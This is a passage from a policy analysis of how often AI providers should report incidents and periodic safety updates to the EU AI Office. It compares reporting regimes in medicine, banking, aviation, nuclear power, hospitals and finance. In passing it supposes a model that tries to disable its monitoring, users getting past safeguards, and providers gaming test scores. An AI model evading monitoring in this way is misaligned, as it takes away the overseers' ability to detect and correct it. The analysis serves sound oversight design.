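Quarterly reports are easiest to justify for a model that changes often, especially if its provider is bad at recognising which changes matter. They are harder to justify when a good trigger already leads the provider to report most new information. A shorter interval is more attractive if updates take little effort to write, but the updates help only if the provider already has the evidence. If nobody has tested the new version, a quick update may repeat an out-of-date conclusion.

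Officials also have to be able to use the new information. If they get to each report a month and a half later than before, the gain from moving to quarterly reports disappears. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which incident reporting makes an AI vendor do more to reduce risks. The size of this effect depends on μ × ρ, where μ is the scale of the enforcement the vendor faces and ρ is the probability that a reportable incident reaches the regulator in a form it can act on. In this model, extra reports that change neither μ nor ρ have no effect on the vendor's behaviour.

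Testing time also limits how often a provider can report. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, so a provider that had to send a full update every month would barely finish one set of tests before the next was due, and would have no time to fix any problems it found.

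## Do more incident reports help regulators find dangers?

AI regulators have received too few incident reports to show whether more would expose dangers sooner. Other industries have collected such reports for decades, but their records rarely answer the question either. To answer it, researchers would have to compare similar companies, or the same companies over time, with and without the extra reports. They have mostly measured easier things, such as the share of reports that officials found informative or that anyone opened.

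The number of reports alone is a poor guide to whether regulators will find dangers. One office of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received about 17,700 urgent reports a year, and its officials complained that real dangers were getting lost among them. Yet a confidential reporting scheme for American aviation has averaged more than twice as many a year, and its staff encourage pilots to send more.

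### Drug trials

A company that tests a new drug on people, known as the sponsor, must send the FDA an urgent report when a patient suffers a serious, unexpected harm and there is some reason to suspect the drug. A harm is unexpected if the sponsor has not already listed it as a side effect. The sponsor has 15 days to report, or seven if the patient dies (Mezher, 2016, *Drug Safety Reports Still Uninformative, FDA Officials Say*). The doctors running the trials get the reports too.

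FDA's *Investigational New Drug Safety Reporting Requirements* (2010) was meant to improve this system. The agency thought sponsors might be reporting many serious events with little reason to blame the drug, and that this "noise" could delay the discovery of a real side effect. In the new rule, it explained what kind of evidence makes a drug suspect and told sponsors to stop sending urgent reports of the outcomes a trial was designed to count, such as deaths in a study of survival, except in unusual cases.

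The rule also added some reports, because sponsors now had to tell officials quickly if a known side effect turned out to be more common than expected, or if several studies taken together pointed to a significant risk. Suppose 12 patients on a new drug have heart attacks. Twelve separate reports would look alarming, but if 11 patients in an equally large comparison group also had heart attacks, the drug is probably not to blame. If only two did, officials need to know at once, and they couldn't learn this from any single report.

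Five years later, the FDA's cancer office reviewed a random sample of 160 urgent reports from 2015 and judged only 22 of them (14%) informative (Jarow, Casak and colleagues, 2016, *The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative*). Thirty-eight reports met all three criteria, but 16 of those described events that doctors would anticipate in such patients anyway. More than half of the uninformative reports concerned side effects that the sponsor had already listed. The number of reports for each drug under study had risen slightly since the rule.

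With a sample of 160, the true share of informative reports could plausibly be from 9% to 20%. At the office's usual volume, a share of 14% would mean about 2,400 informative reports and more than 15,000 uninformative ones a year. The finding comes from a single office, and cancer patients are often so ill that serious events unrelated to the drug are common. Jarow and colleagues worked for the agency that wrote the rule. They concluded that the excess of uninformative reports could compromise the detection of real side effects, which is plausible, but they did not count any side effects that officials had missed or found late.

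Sponsors kept over-reporting largely because they were afraid of misjudging what to report. Robert Temple, a senior FDA official, said in WCG's *A Fresh Perspective from the FDA on the Final IND Safety Reporting* (2022) that they were partly anxious about leaving something out, but he put more weight on how hard the judgment is for small companies without safety experts. Jarow and colleagues blamed legal liability, unclear thresholds and differences between countries' rules. A sponsor that wrongly withholds a report may have to explain itself after a patient has died, whereas a useless report wastes other people's time. Takáts's model of banks, described earlier, predicts excessive reporting under similar pressure.

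Britain has had similar trouble. In *Walking the tightrope of justifiable decision‑making*, Thompson, Murray and colleagues (2026) held focus groups with 23 staff of university trials units, who described balancing sensible reporting against the fear that someone would later judge their decisions inadequate. Because the group was small and made up of volunteers, the study can help explain over-reporting but cannot show how common it is. Thompson and colleagues also give a reason to be careful about raising reporting thresholds. Mild diarrhoea that lasts for weeks may trouble a patient more than a severe bout of a few days, yet a system that records only severe events would miss it. An AI regulator that counted only deaths and serious injuries could similarly overlook a chatbot that made a great many users slightly more anxious.

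Direct contact with companies may have worked better than the rule alone. In *FDA Perspective on Safety Reporting of Serious Adverse Events* (Oncology Practice Management, 2017), FDA medical officer Meredith Chuk said that the agency had shown individual sponsors examples of their uninformative reports, and that those who invested in following the rule had cut their reports drastically. This is an official's impression of her own agency's work, but it fits the explanation that sponsors were unsure where the reporting threshold was.

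The FDA was still clarifying that threshold 15 years after the rule. In December 2025 it replaced its 2012 guidance with FDA's *Investigator Responsibilities* (2025) for the doctors who run trials and a companion document for sponsors. The sponsor document is meant to reduce over-reporting, according to RQA's *Sponsor responsibilities* (2025), a professional association's summary. It revises the advice on comparing groups of patients and adds considerations for small programmes, which may have too few patients to compare.

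### Banking

American banks file two main kinds of report with FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes agency. They must file a currency transaction report whenever a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day, whatever the reason. They file a suspicious activity report when they judge that a transaction may involve a crime.

Banks and similar institutions filed about 163,000 suspicious activity reports in 2000 and about 649,000 in 2007, according to *Bank Secrecy Act* (2009), a study by the US Government Accountability Office. Bankers and officials mainly attributed the increase to new software that flagged more transactions and to public penalties against a few banks, which had made others look harder for suspicious activity. FinCEN counted about 4.6 million reports from financial firms of all kinds in the 2023 fiscal year, though some of that growth came from requiring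 more types of firm to report.

Growth in reports after well-publicised penalties is consistent with defensive filing, but fear of penalties may also lead banks to catch more criminals. The totals therefore don't show how many reports were useful. The two Italian studies described earlier, which looked for defensive filing more directly, reached different conclusions. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large American banks, surveyed 19 institutions and found that law enforcement had followed up about 4% of their suspicious activity reports. The institute was campaigning for lighter rules, and investigators can use a report without contacting the bank that filed it.

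GAO has better data on the automatic cash reports. *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that from 2014 to 2023, financial institutions filed about 167 million of them and law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4% of those, or about nine million, through FinCEN's search system. Opening a report does not prove that it helped, and GAO did not examine how intelligence agencies used the reports.

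Law enforcement agencies reply that a report can become useful years after a bank files it. If someone becomes a suspect in 2026, for example, investigators can use reports of her 2018 cash deposits to learn which accounts she used. A count that ends in 2023 will therefore miss some uses, especially of recent reports. When the banking industry proposed doubling the dollar thresholds for both kinds of report, FinCEN calculated that the change would have reduced cash reports by 65% and suspicious activity reports by 21% in 2018. Law enforcement agencies told GAO they feared losing financial intelligence they needed for investigations.

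The agencies' argument is reasonable but hard to check, partly because of gaps in their records. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) reported that the agencies usually do not track whether reports were useful, so FinCEN cannot tell banks which ones helped. Without that feedback, a bank that files thousands of reports a year has little chance to learn what to look for.

The Treasury set the cash threshold at $10,000 in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. With that adjustment, the threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and at least 90% of the reports in every year since 2014 would not have been required. GAO concluded that FinCEN could reduce the number of unused reports without making the system less useful to law enforcement. The AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations could similarly become too low as more companies become able to afford training runs of that size.

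In October 2025, FinCEN and the banking regulators relaxed some expectations about suspicious activity reports. John Hurley, a Treasury official, said the reports should give law enforcement the most useful information and not overwhelm the system "with noise" (FinCEN, 2025). Banks do not have to do a special review after each report to check whether the suspicious activity has continued. In 2000, FinCEN had suggested that they report continuing activity at least every 90 days (America's Credit Unions, *FinCEN Issues Frequently Asked Questions to Clarify SAR Requirements*). Norton Rose Fulbright's *FinCEN and federal banking agencies issue clarifying FAQs on suspicious activity* advises banks that this schedule is now optional.

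FinCEN also confirmed that a bank does not have to write down why it decided not to file a report. This may matter because a bank that has to explain that decision in a memo may find it easier to file. FinCEN has since proposed a wider overhaul, and by October 2026 people were arguing over whether it would make supervision smarter or just weaker, according to Haque (2026), in *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform*.

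### Aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way into Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made much the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) grew out of that failure. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew use it to describe mistakes, hazards and near misses. It has received over two million reports since 1975, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026), which reviewed reporting systems in nine American industries.

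People report to ASRS partly because reporting protects them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines and pilots, pays for the system, but NASA runs it and has no power to punish anyone. NASA removes names and other identifying details before storing a report. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence, even if the FAA learns of the violation some other way. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

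NASA also employs analysts with the expertise to understand the reports. They are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, and at least two of them read each report. They send an alert if they find an urgent hazard, such as a runway sign that misleads crews, and put the rest in a database that anyone can search. A monthly newsletter tells pilots what others have reported, which shows them that NASA reads the reports.

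A large number of reports is less of a problem in such a system, and repeated reports can even help. If 20 pilots independently say that the same sign confused them, the twentieth report strengthens the case that the sign is at fault.

Wei and Heim note that ASRS has found hazards that no other source revealed. But nobody can say how many crashes it has prevented, because better aircraft, better training and many other changes also made flying much safer over the same decades. Voluntary reports are also a poor guide to how often something happens. If twice as many pilots report near-collisions with drones, there may be more drones, or the ASRS newsletter may have just run an article about them.

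The American railways show that copying the design is not enough. Their regulator set up a similar confidential system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would take part more willingly. Competition makes these companies secretive, and the industry has almost no labour unions, whereas unions help to run one of the FAA's other voluntary programmes.

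### Nuclear power

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reduced its reporting requirements in October 2000. For many events that were not emergencies, it gave plants eight hours to telephone the Commission instead of one or four. It extended the deadline for a full written report from 30 days to 60.

The Commission also dropped some reporting requirements. Plants no longer had to report testing a piece of safety equipment late if the equipment turned out to work, or file written reports on problems that had ended more than three years before anyone discovered them. In exchange, the Commission added a duty to report any single cause that could disable safety equipment in several systems at once, because backup systems don't help if the same fault can disable them all.

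The Commission wanted to stop plants from spending effort on events with little or no importance for safety, and to match deadlines to how quickly its staff needed to act. If nobody at the Commission would use a written analysis in the first month, a 30-day deadline only gave engineers less time to find the cause.

No published study seems to compare what the Commission found before and after the change, so it would be wrong to say that nothing was lost. The closest thing to a test came in March 2002, when workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The Commission's own inquiry concluded that the agency, the plant and the wider industry had failed to review and follow up relevant experience, including known leaks and cracks at other reactors. The corrosion had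 gone on for years, much of that time under the stricter reporting rules. More reports would probably not have helped, because officials were already failing to act on the warnings they had.

The Commission could ask for less because it had other sources of information. It posts resident inspectors at every nuclear plant, who can walk into the control room and read the maintenance logs. The AI Office has nobody in a similar position at OpenAI or Anthropic, so dropping reports on the same reasoning would be riskier for the Office.

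### Hospitals

Hospitals are the best place to test whether the number of incident reports reflects actual safety, because researchers can compare the reports with patients' records. The reports and records often don't match.

Sari, Sheldon and colleagues (2007), in *Sensitivity of routine system for reporting patient safety incidents in an NHS hospital*, reviewed the notes of about 1,000 admissions to one English hospital. The notes and the hospital's reporting system together revealed 324 incidents, of which staff had reported only 54. Incidents had harmed the patient in 110 of the admissions, but the reporting system had picked up just six of those cases. A much larger American review found the same pattern. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department estimated that hospital staff reported about 14% of the events that harmed patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme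 for older people. The most common reason for not reporting an event was that staff had not realised they should.

If reporting systems miss so much, a hospital that files many reports may be better at noticing and admitting mistakes. In *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015) studied nearly six million reports from English hospitals and found no significant link between how much a hospital reported and its death rate. Hospitals whose staff said that reports stayed confidential and led to feedback tended to report more. The result shows that officials can't rank hospitals by counting reports, but reporting may still be useful, since death rates depend on many things besides safety incidents.

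Carl Macrae, a psychologist who has studied safety in aviation and health care, argues in *The problem with incident reporting* (2016) that hospitals learned the wrong lesson from airlines, and that they collect too many reports and do too little with them. Health services encouraged staff to report everything, then treated the growing total as a sign of success. The people who received the reports spent their time sorting and counting them and had little left to find out why things had gone wrong. In aviation, by Macrae's account, safety staff use reports mainly to prompt investigations, and they look for the ones that surprise them.

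His argument is persuasive, but it is an expert's essay, not an experiment. Collecting fewer reports would not by itself add investigators, and a hospital that discouraged reporting could miss surprising cases along with routine ones. Near misses are especially easy to miss because they make up most of what staff see. In a hospital study cited by Wei and Heim, 82% of reported incidents caused no harm, and fewer than 1% caused major harm.

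### What separates useful volume from noise

Wei and Heim describe an incident reporting system by seven choices that its designers make. Applied to the EU's rules for general-purpose models, their framework gives this picture:

| Choice | Main options | EU rules for general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning, or holding companies accountable | Mostly accountability |
| Who reports to whom | Companies, staff, users, victims or others, to a regulator or another body | Provider to the AI Office |
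| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | All three |
| How far the danger got | Hazard, dangerous situation, near miss or actual harm | Mostly actual harm; near misses only as background to a serious incident |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
| What happens next | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | The AI Office can ask questions and request corrective measures |

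How a reporting system should work depends largely on its goal. To hold companies to account, regulators need a modest number of reliable reports on serious events, with penalties for failing to report. They need many more reports if they want to learn about new dangers, and those reports must come from people who have no reason to fear reporting. Wei and Heim say that systems with both goals are rare because a person who may be fined for a mistake is unlikely to volunteer it. They suggest separate systems and note that some industries, including aviation, already have them.

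Accountability has some measured benefits. Wei and Heim cite Kesari (2023), which found that identity theft complaints fell by an average of 10.1% in American states that made companies report data breaches to the state attorney general. This evidence is unusually direct because it measures harm and not just reporting. The drop probably happened because companies took more care once they had to report breaches, so it does not show that officials learned anything from the reports.

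A mandatory system also needs a clear threshold for reporting, because a vague one can produce too many reports or too few. Drug sponsors who feared blame responded to unclear rules by reporting too much. American carmakers reported too little. When the road safety regulator asked for documents on safety defects without making clear which ones it meant, carmakers denied that the problems were related to safety, and one later recalled cars for defects it had said were not. Whether a company reports too much or too little probably depends on whether it is more afraid of staying silent or of what the report will reveal.

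Precise rules can also leave gaps. Some states excused companies from reporting a breach if the stolen data was encrypted, and companies used the exemption even when the thieves had also taken the key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this gap. AI companies could similarly avoid reporting attacks that a model carries out, because it is unclear whether the EU's reporting duty covers them.

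A learning system can accept more doubtful reports, as long as someone has the time and knowledge to sort them. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes that AI agents could help collect information and file reports, and its design includes filters for spurious reports. The filters would be essential because software can file a report with almost no effort, and the growth of banks' automated monitoring shows how quickly the number of reports can rise.

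*Beyond Training* (2026), drawing on work by Chatzipanagiotis, recommends that the EU separate AI incident reports from liability and have an independent body investigate them. It warns that otherwise companies tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them. American aviation has this arrangement, with the FAA writing the rules and the National Transportation Safety Board investigating accidents. Regulators may also not want to hear bad news, because a rise in incidents can make them look ineffective.

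Wei and Heim did not weigh the costs of these systems against the benefits, and all their examples are American. They looked for successful practices in industries with well-established reporting, so their work is more useful for designing a system than for deciding whether an industry needs one.

### How AI compares

AI providers resemble each of these industries in some ways:

| Field | What AI has in common with it | Important difference |
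|---|---|---|
| Drug trials | Companies report on their own products and often can't tell whether the product caused the harm | A trial usually has a comparison group; a chatbot's users do not |
| Banking | Software watches a huge number of interactions and can flag them automatically | A bank reports on its customers and has less to hide |
| Aviation | Near misses are common enough to learn from, and staff often see them first | Hundreds of thousands of people can report, so a report is easier to make anonymous |
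| Nuclear power | A few expert companies run complex systems, and the worst accidents would be rare and severe | Reactors change slowly, and inspectors work on site |
| Hospitals | Harm takes many forms, and people disagree about what counts as an incident | Providers can keep a complete log of what a model did |

The small number of providers makes AI most like nuclear power, and it also limits what regulators can learn from counting incidents. If the AI Office heard of three serious incidents in one year and six in the next, the increase could be chance rather than a sign that models had become twice as dangerous. If nothing had changed and nine incidents fell at random across the two years, at least six would fall in the second year about a quarter of the time. Officials would learn more from finding out exactly how each incident happened.

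Having few providers also makes it harder to protect people who report. Removing a pilot's name from a report hides her among thousands of others, but only a handful of employees may know that a new model tried to disable its monitoring, and their employer could easily guess who reported it. Even an anonymous account of the model's abilities might identify the company. AI staff would therefore need legal protection against retaliation more than anonymity.

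An AI near-miss reporting system could be cheap to run. One estimate cited by Wei and Heim puts near misses in health care at up to 300 times the number of harmful events. At the top of that range, ten providers that each had one serious incident a year would have 3,000 near misses. If two analysts each spent half an hour on every report, they would work a total of 3,000 hours a year, or roughly two full-time jobs. This figure assumes a narrow definition of a near miss, and a system that accepted every odd answer from a chatbot would need far more people.

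Reporting could also be little work for providers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned, points out that companies have to do this work only when something happens, and that regulators can ask for more documents about more severe incidents. For example, a provider might need to write only a paragraph about a near miss but would need to fully investigate a death.

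Providers will not always be the first to know about an incident. Wei and Heim give the example of pesticides, where farm workers, doctors, laboratories and poison control centres all report what they see because the evidence is scattered. AI is similar because a model may cause harm inside another company's product or on a third party's network. Hugging Face, for instance, could have filed its own report after the July breach.

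Regulators could also use the method that exposed under-reporting in hospitals. Sari and colleagues found most of their incidents by reading patients' notes, whether or not anyone had reported a problem. An auditor could similarly check a random sample of a provider's internal logs for events that met the legal test and compare them with the reports the provider had filed. If the auditor found 20 reportable events and the provider had reported four, the AI Office would know that it was missing about 80% of them. User privacy would limit such checks on public chatbots, but a provider's own tests and internal agents would be easier to examine.

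## Do more frequent periodic reports improve oversight?

The best evidence on how often to require periodic reports comes from financial reporting. Several countries have changed how often listed companies must publish results, and some have changed back, which has let economists measure the effects on share prices, investment and the work of financial analysts. Nobody seems to have done a similar study of safety reports.

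### Britain's quarterly reports

In 2007, under an EU directive, Britain began requiring listed companies to publish a short statement between their half-yearly and yearly accounts. The statement had to explain important events and describe the company's finances in general terms, but it did not have to include figures. The Financial Conduct Authority removed the requirement in November 2014, after policymakers decided that frequent reports encouraged executives to think short-term.

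Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal (2019), in *Consequences of More Frequent Reporting*, studied both changes. They looked up each company's reporting history by hand because standard databases fill in missing quarters by dividing up half-yearly figures. They compared companies that the rule forced to report quarterly with companies that already did so by choice.

This method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose investment fell from 8% to 6% of assets at the companies forced to change, and from 8% to 6.5% at the others (invented numbers). The estimated effect of the rule would be a fall of half a percentage point, because the other 1.5 points would probably have happened anyway. The method assumes that, without the rule, investment would have changed by the same amount in both groups.

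Nallareddy and colleagues found virtually no effect on investment in buildings and equipment, research or intangible assets. The rule took effect just before the financial crisis, so they repeated the analysis with later years and got the same result.

The content of the reports did change. Among companies that had reported quarterly by choice, 52% gave both sales and earnings in 2005, but only 19% did in 2010. Once the regulator accepted reports without figures, many companies stopped publishing them. Something else may have contributed to this drop, because the other companies had published no quarterly reports before the rule and so could not serve as a comparison group. In a random sample of 100 companies from 2010, the average report was five pages long, and only 10% of the companies included both an income statement and a balance sheet. Companies also began to publish more forecasts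 of their yearly results, which made up for some of the missing figures.

If AI regulators ask for frequent reports without saying what should be in them, a provider that now publishes detailed test results might decide that a few reassuring paragraphs every quarter are enough.

By October 2016, after the requirement had ended, only 45 companies, or 9% of the sample, had stopped reporting quarterly. People in the industry told Nallareddy and colleagues that companies already had the systems to produce the reports, and that investors might take silence as a sign of trouble. The companies that stopped were more likely to lose analysts, but the remaining analysts' forecasts were about as accurate as before. Investment did not rise, but that comparison covers only 2014 and 2015, and a year is a short time for companies to change their investment plans.

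### America's move to quarterly reports

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) required yearly reports from 1934, half-yearly ones from 1955 and quarterly ones from 1970. Some stock exchanges asked for quarterly reports much earlier, so companies began reporting more often at different times. Economists can therefore compare companies that had just made the change with those that had not.

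*Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia* (Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam, 2017) found that after companies began to report more often, they cut investment in fixed assets, such as factories and machinery, by an amount equal to 1.5% to 1.9% of their total assets. The reduction lasted at least five years.

Kraft and colleagues found that after companies cut investment, their productivity and sales growth fell. If closer scrutiny had only stopped managers from wasting money, productivity should have risen. The cuts were also concentrated in industries where investments take a long time to pay off, and companies did not cut short-term assets such as stocks of goods.

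The likely explanation is that investors can't easily tell a slow project from a bad one. A manager who builds a factory that will lose money for its first year has to publish several poor quarterly results before the benefits appear. If she worries about the share price in the meantime, she may not build it. This can happen even when investors understand her incentives, because they will expect her to favour quick results and judge the company accordingly.

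Other research on the same period found a benefit. Fu, Kraft and Zhang (2012), in *Financial reporting frequency, information asymmetry, and the cost of equity*, used data from 1951 to 1973 and found that more frequent reporting reduced the advantage of well-informed investors over others. It also lowered the cost of equity, the return that shareholders demand for investing in a company. Nallareddy and colleagues put that reduction at more than 0.6 percentage points. The results were similar when Fu and colleagues looked only at companies that had to change how often they reported.

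Butler, Kraft and Weiss, in *The effect of reporting frequency on the timeliness of earnings*, found little difference between companies that reported quarterly and those that reported half-yearly in how quickly earnings information reached share prices. According to Nallareddy and colleagues' summary, timeliness improved for companies that chose to report more often, but not for those required to by a rule.

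### Why the findings conflict

Arthur Kraft co-wrote all three American studies, and their results are compatible. Frequent reports can make investors more willing to fund a company while making its managers less willing to start slow projects. They could also narrow the gap between well-informed and ordinary investors without changing how fast, on average, information about earnings reaches share prices.

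The British and American results on investment are harder to reconcile. The main difference is probably in what the reports contained. American companies published financial figures, whereas nearly all the British companies that the rule forced to report published general descriptions. A five-page statement with no earnings in it gives a manager little reason to cancel a factory. Nallareddy and colleagues tested this explanation by looking only at companies that published figures. They still found no effect, but few of the companies forced to change were in that group.

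By 2007 investors could follow a company through analysts, forecasts and constant news, so one more statement added less than it would have in 1955. Executives may already have been under so much short-term pressure that quarterly statements made little difference.

Evidence from elsewhere is inconclusive. Alquist and Lewis (2026) review the research in *Economic Analysis of the SEC's Proposed Rule on Semiannual Reporting*. They describe a study from Singapore, where only companies above a certain market value had to report quarterly. The study compared companies just above and just below that threshold and found that the requirement reduced the value of small firms by about 5%, with no sign of short-sighted investment and no clear gain in information. In Vienna, companies in the top segment of the stock exchange could stop quarterly reporting. Few stopped completely, but most cut the content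 of their reports, and shares in both groups became harder to trade.

Two other findings in the review are more relevant to safety regulation. The first is that when auditors do some of their work during the year, companies find and fix weaknesses in their internal controls before the year ends. An AI provider that tests its safeguards halfway through the year could benefit in the same way. The second finding is that, between their own reports, the share prices of companies that report half-yearly react almost twice as strongly to results from large American companies in the same industry. Officials who had heard nothing from an AI provider for months might, like these investors, have to guess at its problems from a rival's incident.

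### The American proposal of 2026

The United States may go back to half-yearly reporting. On 5 May, the SEC (2026) proposed letting public companies file half-yearly reports instead of quarterly ones. SEC chairman Paul Atkins wants to reduce the burden of being a public company so that more companies go public, according to Bloomberg Law's *End Quarterly Earnings Reports?* (2026).

The SEC assumed that 20% of the affected companies, or 1,195, would switch. Each would avoid three quarterly filings a year at about $110,000 apiece, saving a total of $394 million a year. The SEC also estimated $159 million a year in new paperwork costs, but it did not put a dollar value on anything investors would lose.

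Alquist and Lewis, writing for a hedge fund trade group, object to both halves of this calculation. If only 9% of companies switched, as in Britain, the savings would be less than half as large. And if less frequent reporting raised the cost of equity by 0.05 percentage points, shareholders would lose between $94 billion and $177 billion. That increase is an assumption, and the best American evidence for any increase is more than 50 years old. But the objection is fair, because a regulator that counts only the cost of writing reports will always favor fewer of them.

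They also point out that companies could choose their schedule again each year, so managers would gain most from switching when they expected bad news. Flexible schedules create a similar problem for AI regulators. California lets a developer specify how often it will summarise risks from internal use, and if a developer moved from quarterly to half-yearly summaries just as its models became more capable, regulators would have reason to ask why.

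The SEC received more than 200,000 comments by the July deadline, most of them opposed, according to Rice Business' *The 10-Q Rarely Breaks Earnings News. So Why Keep It?* The article describes the work of four accounting scholars who support letting companies choose how often to report. They studied more than 240,000 filings and found that share prices barely reacted to most quarterly reports, because companies had usually announced their earnings already. They still value the filings as a standard record that lets investors compare companies.

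The rule was still a proposal in late November 2026. A group of Wharton professors thinks the proposal exaggerates the benefits and underestimates the harm, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026).

### Does importance matter more than frequency?

The Social Science Research Council, an American research organisation, applies this debate to AI in *Quality over Quantity* (2025). It argues that regulators should worry less about how often AI companies report and more about which events are important enough to report at once. Lawyers call such events "material". Under American law, information is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think it important, and courts weigh how likely an event is against how large its effects would be.

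The Council wants public companies to announce material AI incidents the way they announce material cyberattacks, which they must disclose within four business days. It also wants each company's yearly report to include a section on how the company uses AI, who oversees it, the main risks and the suppliers the company depends on. So it does not oppose calendar-based reports, as long as they are detailed enough to be useful.

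It also collected 7,856 filings about AI that companies had made in response to events between November 2022 and September 2025. Nearly all concerned business matters such as contracts and financial results, and safety rarely came up, but the Council had not yet analysed the full texts. Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Google together made under 1% of the filings.

The Council uses these numbers to argue for a dedicated category for AI incidents. They also show a weakness in relying only on reports triggered by events, since companies could already report important AI risks at any time and mostly announced deals. A new category would give them a clear place to report incidents, but they would still have to decide whether an incident was material. The Council says the similar rule on cyberattacks seems to have worked, but gives no figures.

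The bigger problem is that investors and safety regulators care about different things. Suppose a model has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster that would cost the world $1 trillion. The expected harm is $100 million. If the company is worth $100 billion, its shareholders can lose no more than that, so their expected loss is at most $10 million. An honest company could decide that the risk was not material to its investors even though it was very important to everyone else. The $20 million hospital attack described earlier would also be a minor event to a company with billions of dollars in revenue.

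The Council's trigger depends on the effects on a company's operations, customers, legal compliance or finances, so a change to a model is not enough by itself. A safety regulator, however, most needs to hear about a dangerous new capability before it has affected anyone. Companies already track measures such as how often users get past a model's safeguards, and the Council suggests that an unusual change in these measures should prompt a company to consider whether it has something to disclose. Regulators could get earlier warning by using the same idea with a threshold based on danger to the public.

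Some of the evidence on frequency also does not apply well to AI providers. Much of the benefit of quarterly accounts comes from giving investors who trade with each other more equal information, which does not help the AI Office because it does not trade. The main harm comes from executives' fear of the share price, which a confidential report to the AI Office should not affect. A milder version of this harm could still occur if officials compared the same test scores every quarter, because a provider might spend its time on quick fixes that raise the scores and neglect slower research into why its models misbehave.

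Financial accounts are also easier to compare than safety reports. A company has new sales figures every quarter, and accountants largely agree on how to calculate them. An AI model may not have changed since the last report, and two providers may measure the same danger with different tests. The case for reporting material changes instead of reporting more often is therefore strongest where a regulator has already defined what counts as material. Without such a definition, a fixed date at least makes the company check whether anything important has changed.

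### Medicines: fewer reports as knowledge grows

Safety reports on medicines are a closer comparison, because their readers care about harm to the public. In the EU, companies must send regulators a periodic safety update report on each new medicine. In it, the company reviews everything it has learned about the medicine's risks and assesses whether the benefits still outweigh them.

By default, the reports become less frequent as doctors gain experience with the medicine:

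| Time since the medicine went on sale | Interval between reports |
|---|---|
| First two years | Six months |
| Third and fourth years | One year |
| After four years | Three years |

A medicine that goes on sale in January 2026 would therefore need seven reports by the end of 2032, compared with 14 if reports were always due every six months. The company usually has 70 days to send its report after a reporting period of up to a year, and 90 days after a longer one.

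Regulators can override these intervals. The European Medicines Agency takes risk into account when it sets the date and frequency of reports for each active substance on its published list. It can shorten the interval when a company starts to sell a medicine for a new disease or to a more vulnerable group of patients. Regulators can also ask for a report at any time. Most generic copies of well-known medicines need no routine reports.

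The schedule makes sense because trials can miss rare side effects that appear once many more people take the drug. If 3,000 people take a drug in trials and none of them has a particular side effect, it could still occur in as many as one in 1,000 patients. (Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit is about three divided by the number of people.) If a million people then take the drug, up to 1,000 could have that side effect. After several years of use, new serious side effects are much less likely to appear, so each report tends to add less information.

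Companies must report individual cases of suspected serious side effects from medicines within 15 days, to a database that regulators can search. Periodic reports are not meant for such emergencies. When the EU revised its rules in 2010, it decided that these reports should focus on analysing the cases instead of routinely listing them all again. A company can use the periodic report to look for patterns that no single case would reveal.

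It is hard to tell how much frequent reporting helps, because regulators ask for more frequent reports on riskier medicines. A simple comparison might therefore show more harm where reports are more frequent, even if the reports help. Researchers would need to compare similar medicines on different reporting schedules, and no such study seems to exist.

### Would the schedule suit AI models?

Unlike a medicine, which stays the same for decades, a leading AI model may be replaced within months. If a provider releases a flagship model in January and replaces it in July, that model will need at most one six-monthly report. Its successor will restart the schedule, so the reports will never become less frequent.

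Applying the schedule to the provider instead of the model would be worse. A provider whose first model came out in 2023 would have moved to yearly reports in 2025 and would move to one every three years in 2027. It would report less often as its models became more powerful. Experience with the old models would help somewhat in judging the new ones, but much less than ten years of experience with a pill helps in judging that pill.

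AI models accumulate use much faster than medicines do. A popular chatbot can have three million conversations very quickly, and if a certain kind of failure hasn't occurred in any of them, the rule of three suggests that it happens less than once in a million conversations. But this works only if the provider would recognise the failure. The estimate is also a poor guide to rare users who try hard to misuse the model, or to what will happen when the model gets a new tool.

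The declining schedule would suit a model that a business keeps running unchanged for years. The Code has a similar effect because it lets providers skip the six-monthly update on such a model. For other models, it would be more useful to shorten the interval again when something important changes. The AI Office could publish a list like the one for medicines, with frequent reports for models that have new capabilities or new access to computers, and longer intervals for models whose use has stayed the same. Providers would then have less say in how often they report. Officials would have to know enough about each model to keep the list up to date, which is much harder when models change every few weeks.

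### A safety document that missed the danger

Even a report with the right date and a clear purpose can fail. On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that escaped fuel had probably touched a very hot air duct. The danger came from design decisions made decades earlier.

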